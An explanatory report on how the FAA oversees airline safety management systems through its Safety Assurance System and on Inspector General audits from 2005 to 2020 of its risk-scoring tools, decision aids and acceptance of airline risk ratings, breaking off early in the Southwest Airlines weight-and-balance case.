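# Inspector General audits of the FAA's Safety Assurance System for overseeing airlines

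## How the FAA oversees airlines and who audits the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US agency that certifies and inspects airlines. It requires each airline to run a safety management system (SMS), a formal system for finding hazards, rating their risk, controlling them and checking that the controls work. FAA inspectors oversee airlines through the Safety Assurance System (SAS), a set of policies, procedures and software for planning, recording and acting on inspections according to risk. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), an independent office inside the US Department of Transportation, has audited the FAA's oversight of airlines for more than two decades.

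The FAA's main difficulty is judging an airline's own judgement of risk. An inspector can measure the tread on a tire, but can't measure whether an airline is right to rate a hazard "low risk". The inspector has to ask how the airline reached the rating, what data it used and what it left out, and then decide how far to believe the answer. Governments that want to check the companies building the most capable AI models face a similar problem, because those companies also write their own rules for assessing severe risks.

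### The four parts of a safety management system

In 2010, Congress gave the FAA until July 2012 to require airlines to have a safety management system (SMS). The FAA issued the rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), in January 2015. It covers every carrier operating under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, meaning scheduled airlines and larger charter and cargo operators. The FAA counted 90 such carriers in January 2012, a third of them with ten or fewer airplanes. Each had six months to submit a plan and about three years to have a working system. (The rule's text gives the final deadline as 8 January 2018 in one section and 9 March 2018 in another.) *Safety Management Systems* (2024) updated the requirement and extended it beyond these carriers.

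The safety policy, one of the four parts of an SMS, sets objectives and assigns responsibilities. One "accountable executive", who controls the airline's money and staff, signs the policy and has final responsibility for safety. The airline must also specify which levels of management may accept a risk on its behalf.

Safety risk management starts when the airline introduces a new system, changes an existing one, writes a new operating procedure, or discovers a hazard or a control that does not work. Staff describe the system, look for hazards, estimate the risk of each, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they design a control and must assess whether it will make the risk acceptable before putting it in place.

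In safety assurance, which follows risk management, the airline audits its operations, investigates incidents, and runs a confidential channel for employees to report problems. When something goes wrong, the airline has to find out whether people failed to use a control or the control itself was bad. For example, if mechanics keep missing required inspections because they skip a step in a sound procedure, the airline can retrain them. But if they follow the procedure and the tracking software never shows that an inspection is due, retraining won't help, and the hazard goes back to risk management for a redesign.

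The remaining part, safety promotion, is training and communication. Employees need to know their duties under the system, the hazards relevant to their work and why procedures change.

The FAA based its argument for the rule on 123 airline accidents from fiscal years 2001 to 2010 whose causes it believed an SMS could have mitigated. It estimated that over ten years the rule would produce benefits of $205.0 million to $472.3 million and cost $224.3 million, so at the low end the costs exceeded the benefits. The cost estimate excluded fixing the hazards that airlines found, although the benefits depended on those fixes. An airline that assessed its risks well but made no changes would therefore bear all of the estimated cost and get little of the benefit.

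### What the rule leaves to the airline

The FAA's rule specifies the processes an airline must have but lets each airline choose its methods. Each airline must set up its own process for assessing risk and deciding which risks are acceptable. The rule does not define how much risk is acceptable. When the FAA proposed the rule, several trade groups asked it to define an acceptable level of safety because they feared that individual inspectors would otherwise apply their own definitions. The FAA replied that each carrier should use the existing regulatory minimums as its baseline.

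Under the 2015 rule, an SMS operates on top of the ordinary rules about maintenance, crew training, aircraft loading and so on, and must ensure compliance with them. The FAA's advice to operators, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), repeats that an SMS "is not a substitute for compliance with other Federal regulations". Its current instructions to inspectors, *Safety Management System* (2026), say they must not allow an airline to substitute risk acceptance for compliance. On paper, then, an airline that finds itself breaking a rule cannot rate the breach as low risk and carry on flying, and it has discretion only over the risks that remain once it complies.

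The airline also keeps most of the evidence. In 2015 the FAA said the implementation plan was the only document or data that a carrier had to submit. The airline must keep its risk assessment records for as long as the control in question remains relevant. Airlines and manufacturers had argued that they would share less if the public could obtain their safety data through freedom of information requests, and federal law now bars the FAA from releasing SMS information that a carrier submits voluntarily. The protection does not cover records that an airline must keep to show compliance with other rules.

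Commenters doubted that the FAA was ready for this kind of oversight. JetBlue, the Regional Airline Association and others said it was essential to train the inspectors who would assess an SMS. The FAA answered that it had written guidance, had begun training and would provide more.

### Rating a hazard on a risk matrix

The FAA's 2015 rule defines risk as "the composite of predicted severity and likelihood of the potential effect of a hazard". Airlines commonly turn this definition into a grid, with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. SKYbrary's *Risk Assessment Matrix* (2023), a page in an online library of aviation safety material, shows a sample from the FAA's first circular on the subject, *Introduction to Safety Management Systems for Air Operators* (2006). Red cells in that sample mark combinations that are unacceptable and need further work. The illustrative matrix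 below follows the same idea, but it uses words instead of colors and isn't taken from any particular airline.

| Likelihood of the effect | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Here "high" means the airline may not operate until it has reduced the risk, "medium" means it may operate with a control in place, and "low" means it may accept the risk as it is.

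In the 2015 rule, the FAA gave the example of a hazard in which the procedure for loading data into an airplane's flight management computer is confusing. Suppose that over a year pilots file twelve reports of having entered the wrong departure route, and that each time the other pilot caught the mistake before takeoff. If no one caught it, the airplane could turn the wrong way after takeoff, toward other traffic, so the safety manager rates the severity as hazardous.

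The FAA defines likelihood as the likelihood of the effect, and no airplane has actually turned the wrong way, so the manager has to estimate how often the second pilot will miss the error. A manager could defend any of three ratings from the same twelve reports in a year. "Occasional", which seems to fit the number of reports, makes the risk high. "Remote" makes the risk medium, and the airline adds a control, such as a read-back of the route against the written clearance. "Improbable" makes the risk low, and the confusing procedure can stay as it is.

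An FAA inspector who opens the file sees the word "low". The cell doesn't show the information needed to check that rating: how many flights the airline operated that year, whether pilots report all such errors or only some, and what else could keep a wrong entry from causing a wrong turn. The FAA also has no single official grid for such ratings. Its risk management order, 8040.4C, lets a branch of the agency use its existing method, without the order's matrices or its definitions of severity and likelihood, when a safety issue affects only that branch.

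### The SAS cycle

SAS grew out of a program that the FAA began in 2002. The first phase of development was the older Air Transportation Oversight System (ATOS), according to *Safety Management, Analytics & System Integration Division*, an FAA page on the office that runs SAS. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) said that SAS is an oversight tool that creates no safety standards and imposes nothing extra on airlines. The full instructions are in Volume 10 of FAA Order 8900.1, the agency's handbook for inspectors. The oversight process cycles through five modules.

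The Safety Assurance System begins with configuration, the airline's profile. The airline's local FAA office, called a certificate management office, records what the carrier is authorized to do, what it flies and how it operates. The profile determines which inspection questions apply, so a cargo carrier with three old freighters gets different questions from an airline with 700 jets, and a carrier that adds a new aircraft type gets new questions.

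Next, the principal inspectors do most of the planning. Each is a senior inspector responsible for one area of the airline's oversight, such as maintenance. They mark risk indicators for the airline in a tool inside SAS and use the results, with other safety data, to decide what to inspect and how soon. The FAA has tried several scoring tools for this purpose, with mixed success. An office manager then assigns inspectors in the resource module. If too few qualified inspectors are available, some inspections have to wait.

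The fourth module is data collection. The inspector visits a hangar, cockpit or airline office, or sometimes works from a desk, and answers the questions in a data collection tool. Most are yes-or-no questions with room for comments. Every later step relies on these answers, so a careless "yes" can affect all of them.

In the last module, analysis, assessment and action, the principal inspector reviews the answers alongside the airline's history and other data, and gives a bottom-line score from 1 to 4. A score of 1 means no problems. Any higher score requires action, which the office records in a tracking tool and follows up. The result informs the next round of planning. Inspectors can also report hazards they believe are new to the FAA's national analysts, who reviewed about 360 suspected new hazards in fiscal year 2018. One report concerned airlines with overseas operations that the FAA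 does not directly observe.

The loop depends on people recording what they learned. The FAA's report to Congress included a sample analysis of one unnamed carrier, whose safety events had been rising since March 2016 and which had accidents some months later. The analysts noted a general lack of remarks on how the carrier was following up each event and whether its fixes were working.

### Design questions and performance questions

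Data collection tools come in two main kinds. Design tools have questions about whether an airline's process, as written in its manuals, could work, while performance tools have questions about whether the process controls hazards in daily operation.

For example, to assess the design of an airline's de-icing process, an inspector checks whether the manual names someone with the authority to hold a flight, describes the steps for treating and checking the wings, and provides a way to notice when those steps fail. The FAA calls such qualities safety attributes, which also include clear responsibility, working links to related processes, and employees' understanding of their role in safety. To assess performance, the inspector watches crews on the ramp in snow to see whether they follow the manual and whether the wings are clean when they finish.

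An airline can pass on design and fail on performance if staff on night shifts don't read the manual. The reverse can happen when experienced staff get good results from a badly written procedure, though those results may not last after they retire.

Questions about design and performance are harder to tell apart when they concern an SMS. "Does the airline have a process for assessing risk?" is plainly about design. "Did the airline assess the risk of this change?" sounds like a performance question, but an inspector can answer it by confirming that a completed form exists, which doesn't test whether the process works. To assess performance, an inspector has to examine the content, for example by asking what evidence supports "improbable" in the matrix above, or whether reports of wrong routes fell after the airline introduced the read-back. The FAA says in its current guidance that inspectors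 will validate compliance with the SMS rule by assessing the system's performance. That is the right aim, and it is much harder for an inspector than checking a manual.

### The Certificate Holder Evaluation Process

Local inspectors may work with the same airline for years, which gives them knowledge no outsider has but can also make problems hard to see. For a second look, the FAA sends a national team under its Certificate Holder Evaluation Process. The team checks whether the airline's systems comply with the regulations and whether it operates with the highest possible degree of safety, and identifies hazards. It uses the same SAS tools and scores as the local inspectors, and the local office then takes up the findings with the airline.

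The FAA selects airlines for evaluation at random, starting about a year after certification, and plans to evaluate each one at least every five years. It can move an airline up the list if accidents, enforcement history, financial condition or other data suggest higher risk. The FAA conducts an average of three evaluations a quarter, resources permitting. At that rate it would complete 60 in five years, which would cover every airline only if the number of airlines has fallen well below the 90 that existed in 2012.

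In fiscal year 2019 the teams completed 11 evaluations. Southwest Airlines alone took so long that the FAA managed only one other in the second quarter, and it postponed Alaska Airlines because of staffing and other certification work. The FAA reported these scores for the individual elements, or parts of an airline's operation, that the teams examined:

| Score | Meaning | Design | Performance |
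|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues | 9 (19%) | 44 (20%) |
| 2 | Minor issues, no rule broken | 8 (17%) | 44 (20%) |
| 3 | Regulatory issues, not systematic | 19 (40%) | 109 (50%) |
| 4 | Regulatory or systemic issues; FAA does not affirm the design or performance | 11 (23%) | 21 (10%) |
| Total | | 47 | 218 |

About six in ten elements on each side had regulatory or systemic problems, and a fifth had no problems. Local FAA offices were already inspecting these airlines routinely, but the FAA credited the teams with finding issues that were difficult to recognize at the local level.

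A score of 3 can reflect an isolated, minor lapse, and a team that spends weeks looking for problems will find some at any large company. Eleven carriers in one year, several of them small cargo operators, are also weak evidence about the industry as a whole. The gap in the bottom row is still curious. Teams refused to affirm designs more than twice as often as performance, even though inspectors can check design, but not performance, from a desk.

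### From enforcement actions to compliance actions

When an inspector found a violation, the FAA traditionally responded with an enforcement action, a formal legal step such as a civil penalty or the suspension of a certificate. In October 2015, FAA inspectors began to work under a different policy, first called the Compliance Philosophy and now the Compliance Program. If an airline is willing and able to comply, the inspector normally uses a compliance action, in which the airline makes corrections agreed with the FAA and pays no fine. The FAA reserves enforcement for intentional or reckless conduct and for airlines that will not or cannot fix the problem. The GlobalSpec catalogue of standards lists a June 2022 order in which the FAA made the program the overarching guidance for its safety oversight.

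The FAA gave two main reasons for the policy. First, the agency held that many violations come from flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills, and that training or better procedures fix these more reliably than penalties do. Second, accidents had become rare, so the agency needed to hear about problems before they caused one. Airlines and their employees know about many of these problems but will be reluctant to report them to someone building a legal case. The policy fits the thinking behind the SMS rule, in which the FAA had described carriers finding and correcting their own noncompliance as a fundamental concept.

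One drawback of this approach is that a compliance action depends on knowing why a violation happened, whereas a fine requires the FAA to prove what happened. Finding out why usually takes a root cause analysis, which looks beyond who made the mistake. The airline generally does that analysis itself, so the inspector must again assess the airline's judgement, this time about the causes of its own violation. If the airline's explanation is wrong, the correction will probably fail to fix the cause, and the violation will happen again.

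In the 2019 evaluations, the national teams gave scores of 3 or 4 to 191 elements, counting those in custom assessments as well as the design and performance elements in the table. As a result, the FAA opened five enforcement investigations and created 25 custom data collection tools to look further into particular concerns. With only five investigations, fixing the problems depended almost entirely on whether the agreed corrections worked. The small number does not by itself prove leniency, since one investigation can cover many findings and many findings may have been minor.

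### What an Inspector General audit is

Congress set up inspectors general in 1978 to look for waste, fraud and poor performance inside federal departments. The President appoints the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation with the Senate's consent, and must explain any removal to Congress. The office starts many audits on its own initiative, and others are requested by members of Congress or required by law. Its auditors have a right to see the department's records, including the FAA's inspection files, and the Inspector General can subpoena documents from private companies. The office cannot order the FAA to do anything, but it makes recommendations, publishes its findings, and reports to the Secretary of Transportation and to Congress.

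Audits follow generally accepted government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, publishes. The standards require auditors to be independent and to gather sufficient, appropriate evidence for their findings. For an audit of airline oversight, this usually means interviewing inspectors and airline staff, pulling records from SAS, and comparing inspectors' work with the regulations and the FAA's own guidance.

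The OIG sends the FAA a draft of each report before publishing it. The FAA may concur, partially concur or decline to concur with each recommendation, and the OIG prints the FAA's response in the final report. If the FAA concurs, it normally says what it will do and by when. If the OIG decides that this plan meets the recommendation, the recommendation becomes "resolved but open", which means that the two sides agree on what the FAA will do but the FAA has not yet shown that it has done it. The OIG closes the recommendation when it accepts the FAA's evidence of completion, which may take months or years. If the FAA disagrees or proposes something the OIG considers inadequate, the recommendation stays open and unresolved while the OIG presses the FAA to reconsider.

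The FAA's concurrence with a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that anything has improved. Closure of the recommendation is better evidence, but it usually shows only that the FAA issued the guidance or held the training it had promised. It may take another audit to find out whether inspectors then did anything differently at an airline.

The OIG audits the FAA, not the airline. It addresses its recommendations to the FAA, which concurs or disagrees with them. Press coverage often blurs this distinction because an audit may name one carrier in its title and include many unflattering details about it. When auditors find that FAA inspectors accepted a risk rating without testing it, they have shown that oversight failed, though the rating may still have been correct.

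## Risk-scoring tools in the ATOS and regional airline audits

An FAA office can't inspect everything an airline does, so it has to rate the risks itself before it looks at the airline's own ratings. The OIG examined how inspectors make and use these ratings in audits published in 2005, 2010 and 2017. In the first two, it called the FAA's risk-based approach conceptually sound. Most of its criticism was about how the approach worked when inspectors used it.

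### Inspections during the airline losses of 2001 to 2005

After 2001, the large US airlines that route passengers through hubs lost $37.2 billion in four years, while low-cost airlines grew quickly. The OIG's *Safety Oversight of an Air Carrier Industry in Transition* (2005) examined how the FAA oversaw five hub airlines and five low-cost ones. The five hub airlines had closed 42 maintenance facilities and cut 12,873 mechanics' jobs between 2001 and 2003. The auditors concluded that inspectors "were not able to effectively use the oversight systems" to follow such rapid changes.

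At the time, ATOS covered 15 airlines. The other 112 came under an interim program that combined some of the same risk analysis with an older system of fixed inspection quotas. Inspectors tended to react late under both systems. All five hub airlines had record losses and were making similar cuts, but inspectors increased surveillance only at the three in or near bankruptcy. One low-cost airline nearly tripled its destinations and increased its flights by 59 percent between 2000 and 2003, while cutting its number of mechanics by 14 percent. The FAA did not identify either change as a risk. Its database also did not list one hub airline as bankrupt for six of the seven months the airline had been in bankruptcy.

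The OIG counted the inspections that the offices for the five hub airlines planned for fiscal year 2003 but did not complete:

| FAA office for | Planned | Not completed | Not completed, in areas of known risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 617 | 259 (42%) | 151 |
| Delta | 582 | 234 (40%) | 49 |
| American | 614 | 168 (27%) | 78 |
| Northwest | 834 | 147 (18%) | 108 |
| US Airways | 894 | 130 (15%) | 130 |
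| Total | 3,541 | 938 (26%) | 516 |

More than half of the missed inspections were in areas where inspectors had already identified a risk. The table doesn't give the number of planned inspections in such areas, so it doesn't show whether the offices missed those inspections at a higher rate than others. If they made up about 55 percent of the plan, the rates were the same. But ATOS was supposed to send inspectors to the riskiest areas first, so even equal rates would mean that the risk ratings had little effect on which inspections got done.

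Inspectors for five of the ten airlines also told the auditors they were reluctant to identify risks because doing so would generate more inspections than they could complete in a year. A rating system that relies on inspectors' reports will tend to understate risk if every report adds to their workload.

The FAA disagreed with some of the conclusions but generally agreed to carry out the recommendations.

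### Late inspections in the 2010 ATOS audit

In 2008, safety lapses at Southwest Airlines exposed weaknesses in ATOS, and two congressional committees asked the OIG whether the same weaknesses existed elsewhere. For *FAA Needs To Improve Risk Assessment Processes* (December 2010), the OIG reviewed eight FAA offices that oversaw major airlines and 12 that oversaw smaller ones. By then the FAA was using ATOS for 94 airlines.

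Inspectors had to assess the design of each airline maintenance program every five years and its performance every 6, 12 or 36 months. The performance interval depended on the program's "criticality", or how likely its failure was to make an aircraft unsafe.

Both kinds of assessment ran late. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2009, the eight major offices missed the deadline for 207 design assessments, about half of the programs they had to cover. Some programs had gone nearly eight years without one. Inspectors said the guidance had only "suggested" a five-year cycle, but inspections continued to run late after the FAA stated in 2007 that the interval was mandatory. After Congress held hearings on the subject in April 2008, the offices completed 87 percent of their overdue design assessments, so priorities seem to explain at least some of the delay.

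The major offices also completed 340 performance assessments late between fiscal years 2005 and 2009, and the smaller offices, most of which had only just moved to ATOS, completed another 236 late. Just over half of the 576 late assessments concerned high-criticality programs. At the major offices, the average delay was 54 days for high-criticality programs and 96 days for medium-criticality ones. The smaller offices had only three to nine inspectors each but nearly as many maintenance programs to cover as the major offices, which had 15 to 32 inspectors each.

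Over one year, managers also left 237 scheduled inspections without an inspector, citing a lack of staff for 165 of them. FAA headquarters told the auditors that completing every inspection for its own sake was neither practical nor desirable, because inspectors needed the time for areas of greater risk. The OIG agreed that higher risks should come first, but it found that offices had put off inspections of programs with elevated risk. The due date for one inspection of engineering and major repairs moved from December 2008 to December 2012.

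### How ATOS ranked maintenance programs

ATOS gave each maintenance program a baseline score according to its criticality: 84 for high, 56 for medium and 28 for low. The score rose when inspectors found problems, and the programs with the highest scores came first in the queue. The OIG published the scores for one unnamed airline, including these:

| Maintenance program | Criticality | Baseline | Current score | Increase | Rank |
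|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft airworthiness | High | 84 | 141 | 68% | 1 |
| Airworthiness directives (mandatory safety fixes) | High | 84 | 123 | 46% | 2 |
| Weight and balance | Medium | 56 | 86 | 54% | 7 |
| Cargo handling equipment | High | 84 | 84 | 0% | 10 |
| General maintenance manual | Low | 28 | 53 | 89% | 35 |

The manual's score had nearly doubled, but the manual ranked 35th, well behind cargo equipment in which inspectors had found no increased risk. A low-criticality program's score had to triple to equal that of a high-criticality program that was running normally. The FAA rated the manual as low criticality because a fault in it cannot by itself make an aircraft unsafe. But mechanics work from the manual, so an error in it can lead to errors in more critical programs. An internal FAA report had similarly warned in November 2008 that ATOS would miss low-criticality programs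 with a high probability of risk.

The auditors showed that ranking programs by percentage increase instead would have moved the manual from 35th to first. That looks like an overcorrection, because it put the manual ahead of aircraft airworthiness, which was more critical and had gained more points (57 against 25). Ranking by points gained would have put the manual fifth. No formula is obviously correct, but any sensible one has to account for both how important a program is and how badly it is doing. ATOS weighted importance so heavily that performance had little effect on the ranking.

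Inspectors also gave vague reasons, or none, for many of their changes to the risk scores. The FAA office for Continental Airlines raised the risk level for aircraft airworthiness because of a "large number of self disclosures", without identifying the safety concern behind them. The office for Southwest Airlines raised the risk for ten programs without recording any reason. Inspectors realized more than five months later that they had overstated the risk, but those programs had received priority in the meantime. Risk assessments by the FAA offices for Delta and Northwest showed little or no increase in risk while the two airlines were merging, although FAA guidance listed a merger as a likely source of risk.

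The FAA told the auditors that it needed to reconsider whether all ATOS risk indicators should carry equal weight, and the OIG was still raising the issue seven years later.

### How the decision aids worked

The FAA had meanwhile given inspectors separate scoring tools, called decision aids, for airlines that were in financial trouble or were rapidly growing or downsizing. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008) explained them in a report for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The Board had asked for more information after a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost a wing and crashed off Miami in December 2005, killing all 20 people aboard. The airline had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing, and the FAA had not changed its surveillance despite several warning signs.

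Before the crash, the FAA had told inspectors in its guidance to watch for signs of financial trouble, but not when to start or how much change should lead them to alter their inspections. In March 2006 it added the decision aids, in which an inspector scores the airline on each topic by comparing it with short descriptions called word pictures. The scoring for financial stability, which Groff reproduced, covered putting off discretionary spending such as training or advertising, selling assets such as spare parts or aircraft, and losing valuable suppliers.

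| Score | Word picture, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The airline has all three problems |
| 3–5 | The airline has two of them |
| 6–7 | The airline has one of them |
| 8–9 | The airline has none of them |
| 10 | The airline is financially stable |

The inspector added up the scores for all the topics, and a higher total meant lower risk. Surveillance stayed the same if the total was high, but the inspector had to begin a formal risk management process if it was low.

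Inspectors might struggle with this scale. An airline with two of the problems gets a 3, 4 or 5, and the word pictures don't help the inspector choose. The difference between having none of the problems (8 or 9) and being "financially stable" (10) is unclear too. Putting off pilot training and putting off an advertising campaign count as the same problem. The scale also runs in the opposite direction from the ATOS program scores, where a higher number meant more risk.

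Groff considered the aids an improvement and thought they met the OIG's 2005 recommendation for clearer guidance, but said that spotting safety problems caused by financial stress was still "largely subjective". Research offered little help in setting the scores. In Groff's review, one study of 11 large airlines found no link between profits and safety. Another, of 35 airlines, found that more profitable small carriers were slightly safer, but a study of Canadian operators found that more profitable small carriers had more accidents. The most encouraging result linked a difference of one letter grade in an airline's bond rating to a 10 percent difference in the risk of an accident or incident, but only the largest airlines issue bonds. The FAA had once tried to keep a list of "distressed carriers" but found that it couldn't defend the ratings.

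### The 2017 audit of regional airline oversight

Regional airlines fly shorter routes, usually under a major airline's brand, and by 2017 they operated more than 40 percent of US commercial flights. Two senior Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the OIG to examine whether the FAA could spot growth and upheaval at these airlines and adjust its oversight. In the resulting report, *FAA Oversight Is Not Keeping Pace With the Changes Occurring* (AV2018012), the auditors called the FAA's tools for evaluating airline risk "confusing and subjective" and found that inspectors did not adjust surveillance in response to changes because the tools were ineffective.

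The OIG's summary of the audit does not include the number of airlines or FAA offices the auditors covered. The findings are therefore stronger evidence of faults in the tools, which the FAA supplied to its offices nationally, than of how many offices misused them.

Hampton (2018) presented the findings to Congress in *Perspectives on Maintaining Safety and Enhancing Oversight*, two months after the OIG issued the report on 19 December 2017. The main risk-assessment tool in SAS covered organizational risks such as turnover in key personnel, financial distress and rapid expansion. An inspector could mark that one of these risks applied but could not score how serious it was, so a carrier that had lost one manager could look the same as one that had lost most of them. FAA officials did not know where the risk indicators came from, why they had equal weights or whether they were still valid,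 according to passages of the audit quoted in The Hill's *Federal oversight of booming regional airlines lacking, investigation finds*.

The financial decision aid also had an arithmetical error. The Hill reported that its instructions called for nine categories, each scored from 1 to 10, for a total between 9 and 90, but the aid had ten categories, so totals ran from 10 to 100. Since a higher total meant lower risk, the extra category could make an airline look safer than it was. For example, with a hypothetical "low risk" threshold of 60, an airline averaging 6 per category would fall short with 54 points across nine categories but be rated low risk with 60 across ten.

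Many inspectors completely avoided the aid for assessing airlines' finances. The OIG found them hesitant to use it because they lacked the knowledge and information to make such assessments. The FAA required them to use it anyway, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives.

The FAA also had no policy for keeping completed aids. An inspector can learn very little from a single total of 55, but a drop from 75 to 55 over a year is a warning. An inspector can see that drop only if someone kept a copy of the earlier aid, and inspectors who completed an aid only after trouble appeared had no earlier score to compare it with.

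Even an accurate high-risk score might not lead to any change. Guidance was vague about how to adjust surveillance, and Hampton said that inspectors often relied on their own discretion. The Hill reported that inspectors could also close the formal risk process without reducing a high risk, as long as they considered the new level of risk "acceptable". After receiving complaints about training and new pilots' flying skills at a regional airline, one FAA office planned extra observations of new first officers and newly promoted captains, but it ran short of resources and completed only some of them.

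### The Republic Airways bankruptcy

When Republic Airways Holdings, a large regional airline operator, filed for bankruptcy in 2016, the FAA office overseeing it was "caught off guard", according to the audit as quoted by the Atlanta newspaper AJC. The office had not marked the company's financial condition as a risk indicator.

Hampton listed the signs of trouble that inspectors had seen: a drastic fall in the share price, fewer scheduled flights because of a pilot shortage, more pilots leaving, and a lawsuit from a major airline over flights the company had failed to operate. The inspectors didn't believe these increased the risk, and attributed many of them to a pending merger between two of the company's subsidiaries. After the bankruptcy filing, CFO reported, they still made no dramatic changes to their surveillance because they didn't believe the bankruptcy had made the airline less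 safe.

The inspectors may have been right. Research linking an airline's finances to its safety is weak, and regional airlines had not had a major accident since 2009. But the FAA's own guidance treated these events as signs of distress, and completing the decision aid would at least have required inspectors to write down why they thought the guidance didn't apply, so that a reviewer could check their reasoning. In 2005 the OIG had criticized inspectors for waiting until an airline was in or near bankruptcy before increasing surveillance. At Republic, even a bankruptcy filing had little effect on surveillance.

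### An invented example of equal weights

This invented example shows the effect of equal weights. An inspector scores two airlines on five factors, from 1 (little concern) to 10 (severe), and can visit only one this month. The factors, scores and weights do not come from any FAA tool.

| Factor | Airline A | Airline B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New routes | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Change of ownership | 6 | 2 | 1 |
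| Labor dispute | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Turnover of managers | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of experienced mechanics | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.8 | 4.0 | |
| Average with the weights shown | 3.7 | 6.3 | |

With equal weights, the inspector visits Airline A, which has several moderate problems. Airline B has lost most of its experienced mechanics, but its four good scores offset that in the average. With the weights shown, B ranks well above A in risk.

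Any choice of weights would rest on poor evidence, and an airline could fairly object to it. But the weights don't have to be exact to rank A and B. If the other four factors count equally, B ranks above A whenever the loss of mechanics has more than one and a half times the weight of each of them. The FAA could also avoid much of the argument with a rule that any single score of 9 or 10 requires an inspection, or a written reason for not doing one, whatever the average.

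The OIG's criticisms of ATOS in 2010 and of the SAS tool in 2017 are compatible. It said ATOS gave too much weight to critical programs, and those fixed weights obscured what inspectors had recently found. Its complaint about the SAS tool was that it had no weights, which meant a serious finding counted for no more than a minor one.

### The ten recommendations and the FAA's reply

In 2017 the OIG made ten recommendations, several of them about scoring. It asked the FAA to add weighted factors to the SAS risk-assessment tool and to correct the financial decision aid so that its scoring matched its ten categories. It also asked the FAA to check that the decision aids covered the right subjects and weighted each one by how much it could affect risk.

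Under other recommendations, the FAA was to explain the differences between the word pictures and teach inspectors which events should prompt them to complete an aid. It was also to stress the value of completing aids periodically to provide a baseline, and to adopt a policy for keeping them.

The Inspector General recommended that, when a risk score was high, the FAA's guidance should either recommend a change in surveillance or require inspectors to document why they had made none. The Inspector General also recommended that, when a complaint revealed a risk, inspectors make sure the inspections they planned in response took place, with help from other offices if necessary. The remaining recommendation was for the FAA to improve how it collected and analyzed safety data from across the regional sector and to share the results with its inspection offices.

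The FAA agreed with all ten recommendations. In its reply to the OIG, quoted by The Hill, it said it was revising its guidance to give inspectors "more comprehensive and standardized procedures" and improving its tools for assessing financial distress and rapid growth or downsizing. It promised to finish by the end of 2018, according to Hampton.

The FAA missed that deadline for at least one recommendation, which the OIG closed on 23 August 2019. The FAA was still changing the tools in July 2020, when its notice *Evaluation of a Certificate Holder's Management of Significant Changes* (2020) updated the decision aids for financial condition and for rapid growth or downsizing, along with the process that principal inspectors follow.

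### The priority index and the Risk Quantification Models

In January 2019 the FAA launched the Interim Certificate Holder Priority Index, which ranks airlines and other certificate holders, including repair stations, for planning inspections and assigning staff. The FAA said that the index replaced three older tools that had become unusable for this purpose after the move to SAS. It draws on four groups of data:

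- **Safety history:** accidents, incidents, pilot deviations and enforcement actions.
- **Poor inspection results:** the scores that inspectors record in SAS.
- **Risk indicators:** the ones that principal inspectors select for the airline in SAS.
- **Uncertainty:** a lack of recent surveillance, changes of principal inspector and the age of the airline's certificate.

The uncertainty group is a good idea because it makes the index treat a lack of recent information as a reason to inspect sooner. An office can therefore no longer make an airline seem safer by not visiting it. The OIG had pointed out in 2010 that when an inspection was overdue, the risks in that program were "unknown".

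The FAA's description of the index as standardized and objective is only partly true. The index applies the same method to every airline, but inspectors still choose the risk indicators and assign the inspection scores. If the index had existed in 2016, the risk indicators would have provided no financial warning about Republic, because inspectors hadn't marked a financial risk indicator. In its 2021 report to Congress, the FAA also didn't state how much weight each group carries, so outsiders can't check whether the index avoids the equal-weights problem.

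The FAA also uses Risk Quantification Models, which use inspection results and other safety data to produce estimates that help it decide what to inspect first. It did not mention these models or publish their formulas or weights in the same report to Congress. Whatever the formula, a "yes" looks the same in the data whether or not the inspector could properly see the work, so the estimate may be too low. The OIG raised a related concern in its 2026 audit of United Airlines, finding that the FAA did not properly factor inspections done without adequate resources into the airline's risk profile, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices*.

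## Southwest Airlines, 2020: low-risk ratings accepted in place of compliance

The earlier audits dealt mainly with the FAA's own ratings of airlines. In *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), the OIG examined how FAA inspectors handled risk ratings from an airline. In two cases, Southwest was violating a safety regulation, told the FAA that the risk was low, and kept flying. The 2015 SMS rule doesn't let an airline substitute a low risk rating for compliance.

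### What prompted the audit

In early 2018, the OIG's hotline received a complaint about the FAA's oversight of Southwest, including allegations that the airline trained pilots poorly and gave them inaccurate information before flights. On 17 April 2018, an engine failed on Southwest Flight 1380, with 144 passengers and five crew aboard. Debris broke into the cabin and one passenger died, the first US passenger death in more than nine years. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed a fatigue crack in a fan blade, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Blade Fatigue Crack Cited in 2018 Fatal Depressurization* (2019). The OIG did not connect the accident to either of the two cases.

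From July 2018 to December 2019, the auditors reviewed federal law and FAA policy and analyzed FAA data on loading errors. They interviewed officials at FAA headquarters and in the certificate management office for Southwest, as well as airline staff, unions and some of the private inspectors who had approved Southwest's used aircraft. They chose Southwest because of signs of trouble, so the audit does not measure how common the same failures were at other airlines.

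### The weight and balance errors

Pilots use an airplane's weight and center of gravity to set thrust and trim for takeoff, and an airplane loaded outside its limits can be dangerous to fly. At Southwest, ground workers counted bags by hand and recorded where they had loaded them. A gate agent typed the figures into a computer, which sent them to the pilots. The FAA found mistakes in the counting, the loading and the typing.

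The FAA learned in January 2018 that pilots were getting wrong figures, and it opened an investigation because pilots were filing more safety reports. In February, Southwest reported a discrepancy on one flight through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. Under this program, the FAA takes no enforcement action over a violation that an airline reports itself if the airline meets certain conditions, including acting immediately to end the violation.

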